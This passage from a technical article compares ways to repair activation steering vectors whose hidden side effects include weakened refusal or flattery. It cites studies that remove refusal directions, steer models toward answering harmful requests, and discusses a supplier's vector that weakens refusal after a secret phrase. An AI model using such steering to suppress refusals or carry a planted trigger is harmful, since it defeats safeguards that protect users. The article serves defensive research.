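*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes this general version, in which training finds the directions, but its main experiments use a single learned direction. Another option is a broader r. Joad and colleagues computed one refusal direction from a mixture of all eleven of their prompt sets, and removing it from the models' activations suppressed refusals of every kind. When they removed only the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the other kinds of request. However, removing each extra direction that overlaps with the declared trait further weakens the push toward that trait.

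Later layers can also bring the effect back. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction from a model's activations weakened a second, perpendicular refusal direction in later layers. A vector may therefore still affect refusal after projection has set its cosine with the refusal direction to zero.

The formula's most basic limit is that the user must supply r, and a user who doesn't suspect flattery has no reason to subtract it. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) describes a method that partly avoids this limit. The method uses the written explanations of a sparse autoencoder's features to subtract those that seem irrelevant to the declared trait and add others that seem relevant. The user doesn't have to name the second behavior in advance, but the autoencoder must have a feature for it with an accurate explanation.

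### Perpendicular personality traits

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether removing the overlap between steering vectors stops traits from affecting each other. They steered two models with 8 billion parameters toward and away from each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to interview questions from 1 to 5. Then they made the five vectors perpendicular to one another and repeated the test.

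The table shows the difference between steering toward a trait and away from it, averaged over the five traits and ignoring signs.

| | Llama-3-8B: original | Perpendicular | Ministral-8B: original | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the steered trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest change in another trait | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Even with perpendicular vectors, steering one trait typically changed some other trait about as much. The text also became less fluent. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering toward the trait and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering away from it.

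The result is strong evidence that a right angle doesn't prove independence, but it is a weaker test of projection than it seems, because the method turns all five vectors a little instead of holding one fixed. In the team's earlier study, openness and extraversion had a cosine of 0.68. If those were the only two traits, the method would turn each vector by about 21°, and the new openness vector would still have a cosine of 0.37 with the *original* extraversion vector. Some of the remaining interference could come from this overlap. The judge may also link the traits, for instance by scoring any friendly answer as less neurotic.

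*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* transforms the activations so that the steering vectors become perpendicular, and reports that users can then steer related traits independently. This result is more encouraging than the other study's, but the studies differ in traits and method, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### Training a replacement

*OPIUM* (2026) accounts for some of the later layers by training a new vector using activations at a layer after the steering layer. The new vector should produce the same activations there as the old vector on prompts for the declared trait, and the same activations as the unsteered model on prompts for the second behavior. A weight sets the balance between these two goals.

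For the formal-tone vector, the second set would contain harmful requests. Training would then penalize a loss of refusals even if the vector were perpendicular to every known refusal direction, provided the effect appeared by the comparison layer. But the user must still name the behavior and supply prompts that bring it out. The fixed vector must also change ordinary answers without changing responses to harmful requests, which is a demanding requirement. This difference in effect is itself cue-dependent behavior, and a user would need to check that it holds on new prompts.

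### Changing the activation as little as possible

Another approach keeps the steering direction but changes how the program applies it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, scale the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1. They then look for a new activation x, also of length 1, whose cosine with d has a chosen value. Many activations meet that condition, and their method, COAST, picks the one that minimizes

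(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Σ is a table of weights computed from the model's activations on reference texts. It puts a large penalty on changes along directions that those activations use heavily and a small one on changes along directions they hardly use.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters toward answering harmful requests and measured accuracy on six short benchmarks. At the same rate of harmful answers, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition. Most of this gain probably comes from keeping the activation's length constant, since rotating h straight toward d, a simpler method that also keeps the length constant, came within about a third of a point of COAST's average accuracy on every model. COAST slowed text generation by 0.9 to 4%.

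The benchmarks test general ability, and answering harmful requests was the declared behavior, so the experiment doesn't show whether COAST would protect refusal. The formula suggests that this depends on the reference texts. For small changes, and leaving aside the fixed length, the best change is proportional to Σ⁻¹d, which divides each part of d by its cost. Take a direction made of 0.954 formality and 0.3 weaker refusal, and assume that the costs of the two parts don't interact:

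| Cost of changing refusal, relative to formality | Push against refusal per unit of formality |
|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 0.03 |
| Equal | 0.31 |
| One tenth | 3.1 |

If the reference texts contain many harmful requests, changing refusal may carry a large penalty, and COAST would filter out most of the hidden part. If they contain only everyday text, the model may barely use the refusal direction, so changing it would carry little penalty and COAST could make the hidden part larger. Nguyen and colleagues let users choose reference texts or weights that protect particular behaviors, but users must again know what to protect.

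### Steering only some inputs

The program can also add the vector only when needed. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a condition vector for this purpose. The program compares the prompt's activation with the condition vector and steers only if their similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold. The paper warns that the results are highly sensitive to the settings.

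*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows how much it can help to steer only on certain prompts. It compares strengthening a single feature on every prompt, to make a model refuse more, with strengthening it only on prompts that a classifier had labeled unsafe.

| | No steering | Always | Only on prompts labeled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 96% | 86% |
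| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 68% | 9% |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge exam | 69% | 36% | 66% |

The condition removed nearly all of the damage at the cost of about a quarter of the gain in refusals.

Siu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they steered against refusal only when a condition was met. This kept the effect that strong unconditional steering had on refusal and greatly reduced the side effects. Conditional steering did worse for social bias, because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions they had used to set the threshold, and the program steered when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering against one type of hallucination still left Llama-3.1-8B more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

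For the formal-tone vector, the condition would work in reverse, applying the vector unless the request looks harmful. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests without the vector and 70% with it. If the condition detects 90% of harmful requests, the model refuses 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%. The user loses formality only in answers to requests that trigger the condition. This could even work against a vector that weakens refusal after a secret phrase, because the condition has to detect the harmful request, not the phrase. It doesn't prevent second behaviors such as flattery, which appear in the ordinary conversations where the user wants steering.

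### Building a new vector

Rebuilding the vector removes whatever the supplier put into it, even if the user doesn't know what that was. The independent vector from the four-condition test can serve as the replacement. Making one doesn't have to take long, since Aidakhmetov and colleagues used only 20 pairs for each of their clean vectors.

A user gains nothing by keeping only the part of the supplier's vector that points along the new one, because that part is just the new vector multiplied by a number.

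The user has to choose the layer and strength again, and the steering may be weaker than the supplier's. If the supplier trained the vector instead of averaging activations, a simple average may not reproduce its effect at all.

A new vector also keeps every link between behaviors that exists in the model. Even the untampered vectors that Ong and colleagues built averaged 22 to 33 measurable side effects each. The user's own texts may also be unbalanced, and robust averaging doesn't help if most of them are unbalanced in the same way.

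### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Cost to the declared behavior | Second behaviors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | A share c² of its push | Those with no known direction, and those that later layers produce |
| Training a replacement | Whatever the balance between the two goals gives up | Those that the training prompts don't bring out |
| COAST | Little, since the user sets the cosine | Those along directions that the reference texts rarely use |
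| Conditional steering | No effect on the inputs it excludes | All those that appear on the inputs it lets through |
| Rebuilding | New tuning, and possibly weaker steering | Links in the model, and flaws in the user's own texts |

If the supplier is the main worry, rebuilding the vector is the best first step, because it is the only repair here that deals with a planted behavior nobody has identified. If the user's own vector also weakens refusal, the cause is probably in the model or the texts. The user can then add a condition that switches steering off for harmful requests, which avoids the problem without locating it in the activations. Projection takes the least work and combines easily with either repair. Any of these repairs changes the model's behavior, so the user has to test the steered model again, at the strength that restores the formal tone.
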